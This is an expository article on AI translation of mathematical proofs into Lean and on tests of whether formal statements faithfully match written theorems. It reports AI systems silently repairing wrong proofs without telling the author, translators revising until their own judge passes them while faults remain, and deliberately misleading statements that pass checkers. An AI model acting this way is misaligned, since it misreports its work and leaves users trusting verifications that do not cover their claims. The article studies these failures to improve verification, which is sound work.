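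A model can also change the argument before formalization starts. *Unspoken Logic* presents a system that rewrites ordinary proofs into a form that AI translators handle better. The system grew out of a study of fully correct student proofs, where the rewriting only has to remove ambiguity. Rewriting a flawed proof would give a model another chance to fix the argument. Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, describes a pipeline in which ChatGPT explains the known solution to a problem and Harmonic's AI system Aristotle formalizes the explanation. Even if Aristotle translated perfectly, the formal proof would follow ChatGPT's explanation, which may differ from the published proof.

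### The case for repairing proofs

One could reasonably object that a good translator should repair a wrong proof. Mathematicians fix each other's proofs all the time, and few authors would want a system to give up over a misplaced exponent. If the aim is to find out whether a theorem is true, a repaired proof is as good as any other.

Those points are right, but they only support making the repair, not leaving it unmentioned. ChatGPT could return the same Lean proof of the cubic theorem and add that the written factorization is wrong. The user would lose nothing and would know to correct the text. The correction matters even though the theorem is true, because other people may reuse the proof's steps as well as its conclusion.

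A harder version of the objection is that a formal proof differs from a written one in thousands of small ways, so a list of every difference would be useless. But most of the differences are additions that fill gaps between written steps, and a report could leave those out. The reader needs a list of the written assertions that the formal proof does not contain, with what replaced them. For the cubic, the list would have two entries, the factorization and the claim about the signs of the factors. For Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper, a note that the code proves the bound with $m + 5$ derivatives would have been enough. The sphere-packing team that Lee describes did something similar when it disclosed the argument it had replaced, and PaperFormalizer consults the author before some repairs.

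### Formalizations that report the mistake

Before AI systems did the translating, finding mistakes was one of the main reasons to formalize a proof. Lee advises mathematicians who are unsure of an argument to formalize it and see whether it breaks. The Liquid Tensor Experiment began this way. Scholze thought his proof was the kind that needs close inspection, and as far as he knew, every study group working through the theory had stopped before reaching it. He also once had a complete proof of a different conjecture that convinced some leading mathematicians but turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

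From a translator that works around every obstacle, Scholze could have learned that his theorem was true, which was worth knowing, but not whether his own argument worked. Lee names him among the people who contributed most to the project, so the team could ask him about any step that gave trouble.

The human-led project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem produced a clearer case, because the written proof was wrong. The case involves divided powers, which are families of functions $\gamma_n$ that obey the same rules as the expressions $x^n/n!$, such as $n!\,\gamma_n(x) = x^n$, in number systems where division by $n!$ may be impossible. Divided powers are used in crystalline cohomology, one of the tools behind Wiles's proof. In 1965 Roby published a way to build an algebra $\Gamma_R(M)$ with divided powers from any module $M$ over a ring $R$ (a module is the analogue of a vector space).

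While working on the formalization, Antoine Chambert-Loir came across a mistake in Roby's proof. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, locate it in the proof of Roby's Lemma 8, which moves the construction from the ring $R$ to another ring $S$. Roby used the first of these formulas, but the second is correct:

$$S \otimes_R \Gamma_R(M) \cong \Gamma_S(M) \qquad\qquad S \otimes_R \Gamma_R(M) \cong \Gamma_S(S \otimes_R M)$$

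The symbol $\cong$ means that the two sides have the same structure, and $S \otimes_R M$ is the module $M$ extended from $R$ to $S$. Roby left out this extension on the right-hand side, although he had proved the correct formula in an earlier paper. He then used the incorrect formula to give $\Gamma_S(M)$ its divided powers, so his proof that they exist fails at that point.

Like the cubic, this is a true theorem with a wrong step in its proof. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched a correct argument along the same lines in the appendix to a book. An AI system with access to that book could have formalized their argument, and the resulting code would have looked like a confirmation of Roby's paper. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández instead tell the reader which lemma fails, what Roby wrote and what he should have written. They explain that their construction keeps his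 main idea of reducing the problem to a simpler kind of module, and they say where it departs from the sketch by Berthelot and Ogus. They also disclose that one proposition still lacks a formal proof and that their code assumes it as an axiom.

AI systems can report mistakes too. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard describes how he had Claude Fable and ChatGPT use classic papers to write an exposition of finite flat group schemes, a subject he needed for his Fermat project. He then gave the exposition to Logos, a company building a formalization tool. The Logos team told him that one claim was false and gave him an explicit counterexample. Buzzard had read the exposition and missed the mistake, which he then fixed. He was impressed that the AI had proved the claim wrong, where a human reader might have said only that the argument was hard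 to follow.

That mistake was harder to repair silently, because the claim itself was false. A system could have got past it only by changing the claim or leaving it out. When a theorem is true and only its proof is wrong, there is no counterexample to the theorem, but there may be one to a step. For the cubic, Lean can confirm that the written factorization fails:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
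  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
```

The code assumes that the factorization holds for every $x$, sets $x = 0$ and reaches the contradiction $1 = -1$. A translator could return a short proof like this one alongside the repaired proof, so that the author could verify the mistake without having to trust the system. This works only for steps that are false. It would not help in the trace example, where every written step is true but the formal proof does something else.

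## When the formal statement differs from the written theorem

In the cubic and trace examples, ChatGPT changed the proof but kept the theorem. A misformalization is instead a formal statement or definition that does not mean what the written one means, so premise B fails. The fault can be in the formal statement of the theorem, in a definition several files away, or in a lemma inside a proof, as with the bound in Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper.

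### A domain that includes zero

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers. In his Xena Project post, Buzzard shows how easily a translation can lose that condition. This is a slightly rearranged version of his example, with a disproof added:

```lean
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

example : ¬ Fermat := by
  intro h
  exact h 3 0 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
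```

The `def` line names a statement without proving it (`Prop` is Lean's type of statements). The statement, on the next line, is that $a^n + b^n$ is different from $c^n$ for all natural numbers $n, a, b, c$ with $n$ at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The `example` uses this case to prove that the statement is false. `intro h` assumes the statement, and the last line applies it to $n = 3$ and $a = b = c = 0$. There `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculation, confirms the arithmetic and produces a contradiction.

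Lean compiles the definition even though the statement is false, because defining a statement doesn't require proving it. Only a proof of it would fail to compile. Mathlib's version avoids the problem by requiring $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be nonzero.

A wrong object can change a theorem's meaning, just as a wrong domain can. Ma's lecture slides *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (2026) describe a translator that writes `pi` where it should write `Real.pi`. Lean can then treat `pi` as a variable for any number, which turns a true formula about the sine function into a false claim about all numbers.

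### A conclusion that holds for every function

The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compare three Lean versions of it. The faithful one concludes `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`: there is a point $x$ in the set $K$ where $f$ is at least as large as at every point $y$. Another version swaps the two halves of that conclusion:

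```lean
import Mathlib

theorem extreme_value (K : Set ℝ) (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  intro y hy
  exact ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The first two lines of the theorem correctly introduce the set $K$, assumed compact and nonempty, and the function $f$, assumed continuous on $K$. The conclusion is now that for every $y$ in $K$ there is some $x$ in $K$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$. This $x$ may depend on $y$, so the proof takes $x = y$ and uses the fact that $f(y) \le f(y)$. The statement holds for every function on every set, so it does not establish that $f$ attains a maximum.

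Here Lean would warn that the proof uses none of the three assumptions, which is a clue. A longer proof might use the assumptions without needing them, and then Lean would give no warning.

The remaining version in Mohammad and Sheikh's comparison has the right conclusion but leaves out the assumption that $K$ is not empty. This makes it false, since an empty set has no point at which $f$ could attain any value. The written theorem also leaves out the assumption, because mathematicians take it for granted. A word-for-word translation is therefore wrong, and a faithful one has to state the assumption explicitly.

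### Values for undefined expressions

A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, mathlib uses a default value, usually 0. For example, division by zero gives 0. The function `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, also gives 0 when the set is empty.

```lean
import Mathlib

example (S : Set ℕ) (hS : S = ∅) : sInf S ≤ 100 := by
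  rw [hS, Nat.sInf_empty]
  norm_num
```

The statement takes a set $S$ of natural numbers, assumes that it is empty and concludes that its least element, written with `sInf`, is at most 100. The `rw` line replaces $S$ with the empty set, then replaces the empty set's least element with its default value, 0. `norm_num` confirms that $0 \le 100$. If a paper claims that the smallest number with some property is at most 100, readers take this to mean that such a number exists. A formal statement that uses `sInf` is also true if no number has the property, so a system could prove it by proving that none does, even though this would show that the paper's claim is wrong.

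Ma's example of a default value is the derivative of a step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 from 0 onwards.

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def H : ℝ → ℝ := fun x => if 0 ≤ x then 1 else 0

example (hjump : ¬ DifferentiableAt ℝ H 0) : deriv H 0 = 0 :=
  deriv_zero_of_not_differentiableAt hjump
```

The `def` line defines the function, and `noncomputable` means that Lean does not require a program that can calculate it. The `example` assumes that $H$ has no derivative at 0, which is true because $H$ jumps there, and concludes that `deriv H 0` equals 0. The last line cites the mathlib theorem that gives 0 as the default value. To state that a derivative exists and equals 0, Ma recommends `HasDerivAt H 0 0`, which is correctly false for the step function.

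The effect of a default value depends on whether it appears in a theorem's conclusion or its assumptions. In a conclusion, `deriv f x = 0` is weaker than "the derivative of $f$ at $x$ is 0", because it also holds where $f$ has no derivative. In an assumption, it can make the theorem false, because the theorem then also covers functions that lack a derivative at some points. For example, a function on the real line whose derivative is 0 everywhere is constant, but a step function satisfies `deriv f x = 0` for every $x$ and is not constant.

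Integrals have the same problem. As Ma explains, the integral of $\sin(x)/x$ from 1 to infinity exists as the limit of integrals over longer and longer intervals, but not as a Lebesgue integral, mathlib's standard kind, because the integral of $|\sin(x)/x|$ is infinite. Mathlib therefore assigns it the default value 0, although the limit is about 0.62.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean is truncated: $5 - 3$ is 2, but $3 - 5$ is 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Karazoupis used this to build his deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture. The version he started from says that every even number from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes. Instead of requiring the sum $p + q$ to equal $n$, his statement requires a truncated difference to be 0. In Lean, a statement of this kind looks like this:

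```lean
import Mathlib

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (heven : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 := by
  exact ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The opening line assumes that $n$ is even and at least 6. The conclusion is that there are two primes $p$ and $q$, neither equal to 2, such that $(p + q) - n = 0$. With ordinary subtraction this would mean $p + q = n$, but with truncated subtraction it means only $p + q \le n$. The proof uses $p = q = 3$ for every $n$. The four `norm_num` calls check that 3 is prime and isn't 2, once for $p$ and once for $q$, and `omega` checks that $6 - n$ is 0.

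Karazoupis ran his version through Comparator, a Lean tool for checking submitted proofs, and it passed all six kernel checks. He had added no axioms and had left the definitions of primes and arithmetic unchanged. A numerical test exposes the fault immediately, since $3 + 3$ is not 20. When he separately checked 999,998 even numbers, the pair had the right sum only for 6. He introduced the fault deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a statement can pass but doesn't measure how often translators produce one. The result is also no evidence against the kernels, which correctly accepted a proof of a true statement.

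### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true whatever its conclusion. These assumptions can appear outside the theorem's own statement. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's online chat, warned of inconsistent variables placed before a theorem, but said such tricks had been rare so far.

```lean
import Mathlib

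variable (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n)
include h₁ h₂

theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  omega
```

The `variable` line declares a number $n$ and assumes that it is less than 3 and greater than 5. The `include` line adds these assumptions to every theorem that follows. The `theorem` line then looks like an unconditional claim that $2 + 2 = 5$, and `omega` proves it from the contradiction. Since assumptions are not axioms, `#print axioms` would show nothing wrong. `#check two_add_two` would reveal the problem, because it prints the full statement, including the two assumptions.

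A contradiction in a research paper's assumptions can be much harder to see. For example, a theorem might begin "let $F$ be a field with six elements", but no such field exists, because the number of elements in a finite field is always a power of a prime. The filter that Zhou and colleagues used for contradictory assumptions works only if the prover finds the contradiction.

### A special case under the theorem's name

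Lagrange's four-square theorem says that every natural number is the sum of four squares, such as $7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1$. It takes some work to prove. The following theorem takes one line:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem four_squares (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ a b c d : ℕ, a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 + d ^ 2 = n ^ 2 :=
  ⟨n, 0, 0, 0, by ring⟩
```

The formal statement is that $n^2$ is a sum of four squares for every natural number $n$, when it should be that $n$ itself is. It therefore covers only perfect squares. The last line uses $n$ and three zeros, and `ring` confirms that their squares add up to $n^2$.

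Unlike in the other cases, the formal statement here is a correct consequence of the theorem. It would be fine under an accurate name, as would much of the code that accompanies research papers. A team may formalize a corollary or a special case first because it is easier or because the rest isn't ready. The mistake occurs when a reader assumes the code covers the main theorem.

### The Lean code in OpenAI's October release

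On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Buzzard estimates that around 45% of them have some Lean code. He separately counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In some cases it covers only intermediate results. His impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

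Buzzard's example is paper 194, which presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture is about local rings, which describe the geometry around a single point. Each has a multiplicity, a whole number that is 1 at a smooth point and usually larger where a shape crosses itself or has a sharp tip. If $R \to S$ is a flat local map between two (Noetherian) local rings, which roughly means that $S$ varies over $R$ without sudden jumps, then the conjecture says that

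$$e(R) \le e(S),$$

where $e$ is the multiplicity. The paper states this without restrictions on the dimension or on the kind of numbers involved. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that result an impressive achievement in itself, but the check doesn't cover the conjecture, which for now depends on the written proof.

OpenAI never said that the code for these papers proved their main theorems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises formalizations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, reports that OpenAI's notes also describe the papers as being at different stages of verification. But summaries can easily omit such details. The catalogue puts a "Lean" badge on each family of related papers that has a formalization, but a family can contain several papers,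 and the badge doesn't show which theorem the code proves.

The count of 38 does not show that the other 252 or so statements are faithful. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November Buzzard wrote that people had still not done the tests systematically, although he had no reason to expect failures. Readers have started to look at individual papers. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture in topology and category theory, also omits the main theorem.

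### Why weak statements get through

If a translation turns a true theorem into a false statement, as when Fermat's Last Theorem is stated without excluding zero, no proof exists. The proof search fails, which gives a person or another agent a reason to recheck the statement. If the translation is true but weaker than the theorem, or has no content, the search succeeds, often faster than it would for the real theorem, so most misformalizations that survive are weak ones.

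Automatic repair can make this worse, because any assumption that a system like Paper2Lean adds after failed attempts weakens the statement. A system that stops once it has a proof has no comparable trigger for strengthening the statement.

Mohammad and Sheikh measured how well a proof search detects unfaithful formal statements. They took statements from mathlib, altered many of them mechanically and ran a short automated search on each, treating a statement as suspect if the search found no proof. This flagged 41.2% of the altered statements and 3% of the faithful ones. (They attribute the 41.2% to type-checking in their abstract, but to the proof search in their results table.) The search did best on statements with a missing assumption, flagging 62% of them, because removing an assumption tends to make a theorem false. It flagged only 18% of the statements in which the type of an object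 had been changed.

When the goal is to disprove a conjecture, the danger is instead a formal statement that is too strong, because it may be easy to refute. For example, Lean would accept the disproof of `Fermat` above, but that disproof doesn't refute Fermat's Last Theorem. Leech and colleagues count 21% of the results in OpenAI's release as counterexamples. For those, a reader should check whether the formal statement leaves out one of the conjecture's assumptions.

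An open conjecture has no proof or disproof that could reveal an error in its formal statement. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code outside mathlib. Until someone settles the conjecture, the only way to find a mistake is to examine the statement and its definitions.

### What a successful proof reveals about the translation

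A successful proof is still some evidence that the translation is right. How much depends on how likely a proof would be if the translation were wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{proof})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{proof})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{proof} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{proof} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

In Mohammad and Sheikh's test, the search proved 97% of the faithful statements and 58.8% of the altered ones, so the last factor, the ratio of these two rates, is about 1.65. If four out of five translations were faithful, a successful proof would raise the probability that a translation is faithful from 80% to about 87%. The gain is modest, and the test was easy, because the faithful statements were already theorems in mathlib.

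The evidence is much stronger when almost any mistake would make the statement false, as is probably true of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. Even there, a definition loose enough to cover other groups would make the theorem's list too broad and the theorem easier to prove. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's formalizations, which is additional evidence.

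For hard open problems, a successful proof can be evidence against the translation. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9%, at least in part. A system that starts from formal statements of such problems might likewise prove 9% of the faithful ones. If one statement in a hundred is trivial by accident, and the system proves all of those, then out of 10,000 statements it would prove about 891 faithful ones and 100 trivial ones. About one in ten of the proved statements would be wrong, compared with one in a hundred of the original set. OpenAI's model wrote papers in ordinary language, so these figures don't describe its release, but the same reasoning applies to any system that picks out its successes from a large set of formal problems.

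If the written theorem is false, a faithful translation would also be false and would have no proof. Any proof that Lean correctly accepts must therefore be of a different statement.

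## Can a machine tell whether a translation is faithful?

The written theorem is not part of Lean's input, so an automatic test of faithfulness has to compare the code with something else. Researchers have tried using formal statements that people already trust, English versions of the code, and AI systems that read the text and the code side by side. The best tests catch most mistakes on easy material but do worse on graduate-level mathematics. A test can also become much less informative if the translator keeps revising its work until it passes.

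### How often translations are wrong

Some of the early figures come from ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems with formal statements that were meant to be the correct answers for testing translators. In 2024, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues checked the versions that people had ported to Lean 4 and found faults in 31.8% of the entries.

Mohammad and Sheikh ran a pilot study on 400 translations of graduate-level analysis, produced by an AI system that they describe as state of the art but do not name. Human labellers found that 19% of the translations differed in meaning from the original. In the Paper2Lean project, experts judged only about 4% unfaithful, but that system repairs statements that its own agent flags as unfaithful, and its papers were all in optimization.

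The success rate is much lower for difficult material and weaker systems. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collected about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks and tested open models that are far less capable than current agents. The best results were 16.7% for definitions and 9.8% for statements, counting only output that compiled and that an AI judge considered faithful. On about 700 items with the longest chains of prerequisites, the best model scored 2.6%. These percentages depend on the accuracy of the judge, which was wrong on a quarter of the theorem statements in a separate test described below.

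### Compiling the statement

The test that takes the least work is to compile the formal statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. This catches syntax errors and some mismatched types but few changes of meaning. When Mohammad and Sheikh deliberately altered statements from mathlib, compiling caught 11.4% of the alterations.

Compile rates can rank translators in the wrong order. Patel and colleagues compared six models trained specifically to translate theorem statements. Kimina's output compiled most often, in 27.3% of cases, but the judge accepted only 8.4% of what compiled, the lowest share of the six. ReForm's output compiled in 19.0% of cases, and the judge accepted 48.4% of that. Overall, about 9.2% of ReForm's translations both compiled and were accepted, four times Kimina's 2.3%.

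Sending compiler errors back to the translator gets more statements to compile but does little to correct their meaning. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 competition problems, giving the translator a written solution to each. Compiler feedback raised the share of statements that compiled from 68% to 95%. Of the statements that compiled, an outside AI judge accepted about 78% without feedback and 79% with it.

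### Proving the translation equivalent to a reference

A stricter test is available when a correct formal version already exists to serve as a reference. Poiroux and colleagues' BEq+ uses a fixed set of Lean tactics to try to derive the new statement and the reference from each other. If both derivations succeed, the two statements count as equivalent. This test tolerates harmless differences, such as reordered assumptions, that comparing the code as text would flag.

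The test is limited because it needs a trusted formal statement as a reference. Benchmarks provide these, but a new research paper does not, and anyone who already had one for the paper's theorem would not need to test another.

There is also a logical difficulty. Any two statements that have proofs are equivalent, whatever they are about:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hQ : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
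  ⟨fun _ => hQ, fun _ => hP⟩
```

The `example` takes two statements, `P` and `Q`, with a proof of each. It derives `Q` from `P` by using the proof of `Q` and ignoring `P`, and it does the same in the other direction. Bastounis and colleagues, making a more general point, give a pair of statements that illustrates the problem: there are infinitely many odd numbers, and there are infinitely many primes. If a translator confused the two, a strong enough prover could still show that the translation was equivalent to the reference. The tactics therefore have to be too weak to prove both theorems from scratch, so they will also miss some real equivalences that take work to prove.

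Hirtz and colleagues dealt with this by adding a screening step. They took 91 translations of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, each of which had compiled, passed an AI judge, and had a human-written counterpart. A language model wrote proofs that the two versions were equivalent, Lean checked the proofs, and another model looked for any that proved the two versions separately.

- Lean confirmed 70 of the 91 as equivalent.
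- In 8 cases the human reference was defective or unfinished.
- In 11 cases neither equivalence nor a difference could be established.
- One equivalence proof was of the empty kind that the screen was meant to catch.
- In one case the new translation was wrong.

This is good evidence that an AI judge's approval helps identify faithful translations of Olympiad problems, which use elementary objects that mathlib already defines. It also shows that human references contain mistakes.

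### Probing a statement's consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh's own test does not use a reference. An AI system reads the written theorem and writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from the theorem or imply it. The system also gets a damaged copy of the theorem, for example with an assumption removed, and writes probes that distinguish the original from the damaged copy. Lean then runs for up to 30 seconds per probe to try to determine how the probe relates to the translation.

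In one case, the theorem was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, but the translation omitted the word "closed". Testing the translation with $f(x) = 1/x$ on the open interval from 0 to 1 exposed the error, because that function is continuous there but not uniformly continuous.

The test caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. The first figure probably overstates how well the test works, since the benchmark's alterations and the damaged copies that the probes rely on follow the same list of error types. On 384 translations that an AI system had produced naturally, the test's agreement with two experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge's agreement with the experts was 0.58, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.81.

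The theory behind the test has the flaw described above. Mohammad and Sheikh call a translation faithful if it is provably equivalent to what competent mathematicians would write. Their own example of a bad translation is the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped. This version counts as faithful under their definition, because it and the real theorem can both be proved, and any two provable statements are provably equivalent. In practice, the time limit and the simple tactics prevent Lean from finding most such equivalences.

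One of their failures is also more serious than they suggest. The written theorem was that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if only the identity goes to the identity, then no two elements go to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses, and this made the statement false. For example, adding the two entries of a pair of natural numbers sends only $(0,0)$ to $0$, but sends both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $1$. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as one of convention. The probes found no difference, so the test passed the false statement as a faithful translation, although a separate comparison of the types in the two statements did flag the change.

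### Translating back into English

Another approach is to have a model translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. This appeals to a paper's author, who can read the comparison without knowing Lean.

Back-translation can miss a mistake because English can hide the same differences that caused it. A model might translate `deriv H 0 = 0` as "the derivative of $H$ at 0 is 0" even if $H$ has no derivative there and the 0 is a default value. A careless translator would have started from that same sentence. The model might also turn Karazoupis's misleading Goldbach statement into "$p + q - n = 0$" without mentioning that the subtraction gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. A careful back-translation would state these details, but the model would have to know which ones matter.

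### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model used to check whether the Lean code means the same thing as the written statement. Some judges give only a verdict. The one in Hirtz and colleagues' system first breaks the written statement into components, then checks the code for missing, wrong or extra ones.

Mohammad and Sheikh compared a judge with the other tests on their altered statements. The last column of this table applies their detection rates to 1,000 translations, of which 190 are unfaithful, as in their pilot.

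| Test | Altered statements detected | Detected when a type was changed | Unfaithful translations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | 11.4% | 31% | 168 |
| Searching for a proof | 41.2% | 18% | 112 |
| Translating back into English | 58.9% | 40% | 78 |
| AI judge | 63.3% | 42% | 70 |
| Probes | 89.6% | 66% | 20 |

At these settings, each test also flags 2% or 3% of the 810 faithful translations, or about 16 to 25 of them. Every test except compiling does worst on changes of type.

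To test how judges handle graduate-level mathematics, Patel and colleagues built MA-Align, a set of 200 definitions and statements from their textbooks. A language model had translated each one into Lean, all the translations compiled, and people labelled each translation as aligned or misaligned. Patel and colleagues chose the items to balance the two labels better, so a judge guessing at random would be right about half the time.

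| Judge | Accuracy on CriticLeanBench, an easier set | MA-Align definitions | MA-Align statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean, smaller version | 84.4% | 68% | 56% |
| CriticLean, larger version | 86.4% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 with worked examples | 79.0% | 86% | 80% |

The smaller version of CriticLean, a model trained for this task, fell from 84.4% to little better than guessing. GPT-5.2 did better on the graduate material than on the easier set, but Patel and colleagues suspect this is partly because the worked examples in its prompt came from the same textbooks. They used the larger CriticLean to score the translators in their main experiment because GPT-5.2 was expensive and proprietary.

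A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the test items, so a single figure means little. Hirtz and colleagues' judge was right on 85.7% and 88.8% of the items in two public sets. On 45 drafts they had picked to include many subtle errors, it agreed with three Lean annotators 71.1% of the time. A good translator's faulty drafts are more likely to resemble these 45.

Judges can also be biased toward a particular form of translation. Most of the 300 competition problems that Hirtz and colleagues used ask for an answer, as in "find the largest $n$ such that …". Without a solution to work from, a translator can faithfully state only that such an $n$ exists. In one setup, the translator instead put a guessed answer into the theorem for 70.9% of the problems, and nearly half of the guesses that compiled were wrong. The outside judge still passed more of that translator's statements (55.3%) than of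 the final system's (50.3%), which almost never guessed. Hirtz and colleagues found that most of the judge's rejections of their final system were for leaving the answer open.

People who build collections of formal statements still do much of the checking themselves. For *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) translated 430 problems from a graduate algebra textbook. They could largely automate the translation, but checking that the formal and written statements matched was the most laborious part and required careful human oversight.

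### When the translator works to satisfy the judge

A natural next step is to give the judge's criticism to the translator and have it try again. Hirtz and colleagues did this and measured the result with two judges, the one giving feedback and a separate one that gave none.

When the translator received only compiler feedback, 74.7% of the 300 statements compiled and were faithful according to the loop's judge, and 75.0% according to the outside judge. When the translator also received the loop judge's criticism, that judge's figure rose to 93.7%, while the outside judge's rose to 77.3%.

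Nearly three quarters of the faults disappeared by one measure, but about a tenth by the other. The outside judge is strict, since it requires four favorable verdicts out of four, and some of what it rejected may have been fine. But it was equally strict before the feedback, so strictness cannot easily explain why the two figures diverged. More likely, the translator mostly removed what its own judge flagged and kept the faults that judge missed. A high pass rate from a judge that also supplies the feedback is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, as is approval by Paper2Lean's own agent. Paper2Lean's 4% error rate is stronger evidence because human experts made the comparison.

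### Finding the faulty phrase

A single verdict on a whole statement does little to help an author find the error. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) have models link each phrase of the written statement to the Lean code that expresses it and label each link faithful or unfaithful. The models also label phrases with no counterpart in the code, because a missing assumption is a defect but a missing remark is not.

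One example from ProofNet is a problem about a vector space $V$ in Sheldon Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*, where an earlier page allows real or complex scalars. The formal statement allows only complex scalars. The problem never mentions scalars, so a judge that compares only the problem with the formal statement cannot find the mistake. ProofNet included this statement as a correct answer.

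Four experts spent about eight person-months building the test set, FaithAlign. It has 460 items with 4,982 links, and 296 of the items contain at least one defect. Each item comes with the definitions and conventions that a reader needs. Feng and colleagues tested eight models, of which GPT-6 Astra found defects best:

- Its verdicts on whole items, inferred from the links, were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items.
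- It found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects.
- Its score for locating defects was 47.8%. The score combines the share of real defects found with the share of reported defects that are real.
- For defects that depend on the surrounding text, such as the one in Axler's book, it failed to make the link at all in 68.6% of cases.

The first figure is much better than any judge's accuracy on MA-Align, and it comes from a newer model that had the context supplied by hand. It may be good enough for deciding whether to accept or reject a translation, at least for material like this, but it isn't good enough for repairing one, because a translation resubmitted with the reported defect fixed may still contain another. Repeated attempts don't help much, since nearly two thirds of the defects, averaged over the models, went undetected in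 all three attempts.

Feng and colleagues then removed the written context and any stated assumptions from 146 items. This left the question open for 85 of them, because the statement had one reasonable reading that matched the code and another that did not. GPT-6 Astra recognized this only 28.2% of the time, and usually picked one reading and gave a definite verdict. When the context spelled out each reading, the model judged both correctly in 96.9% of cases.

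### Comparing the structure of two proofs

All of these tests concern statements. Much less work has tested whether a formal proof follows the written one. In *ProofFlow* (2025), a language model splits the written proof into steps and builds a dependency graph recording which earlier steps each one uses. The system then translates each step into a separate lemma that may use only those earlier steps. It gives the finished translation a single score based on whether the code compiles, whether the steps keep their meaning, and whether the formal proof keeps the structure of the written one. On 184 undergraduate problems, whose solutions people had split into steps by hand, this method scored 0.545 out of 1, compared with 0.123 for translating the whole proof at once.

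Comparing graphs can detect changes to a proof's structure but not changes within its steps, as the earlier trace and cubic examples show. ChatGPT's Lean proof about the trace omits the written proof's change of coordinates, so its graph is visibly different. The corrected proof about the cubic differs from the wrong one only in the contents of two steps, so their graphs match. Detecting that repair requires comparing the proofs step by step, which again means relying on AI judges that sometimes make errors.

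A graph can also be misleading in the other direction, because a strict comparison would count the routine steps that Lean needs as differences.

### Meta's 26 textbooks

Meta has made the largest attempt so far to rely on AI judges. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (May 2026) reported that their system had translated 26 open-access textbooks into "a verified library" of over 45,000 Lean declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. The books ranged from real analysis to algebraic geometry. The system used thousands of agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 4.6, and took about a week per book, with little or no human involvement.

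A script identified 4,007 definitions and theorems to translate. The system counted 2,855 of these, or 71.3%, as done. For each one, an agent found the matching Lean declaration, and three AI judges scored it from 0 to 5, one on faithfulness to the book, one on whether the proof was genuine, and one on the quality of the code. An item needed at least 3 from every judge to count as done.

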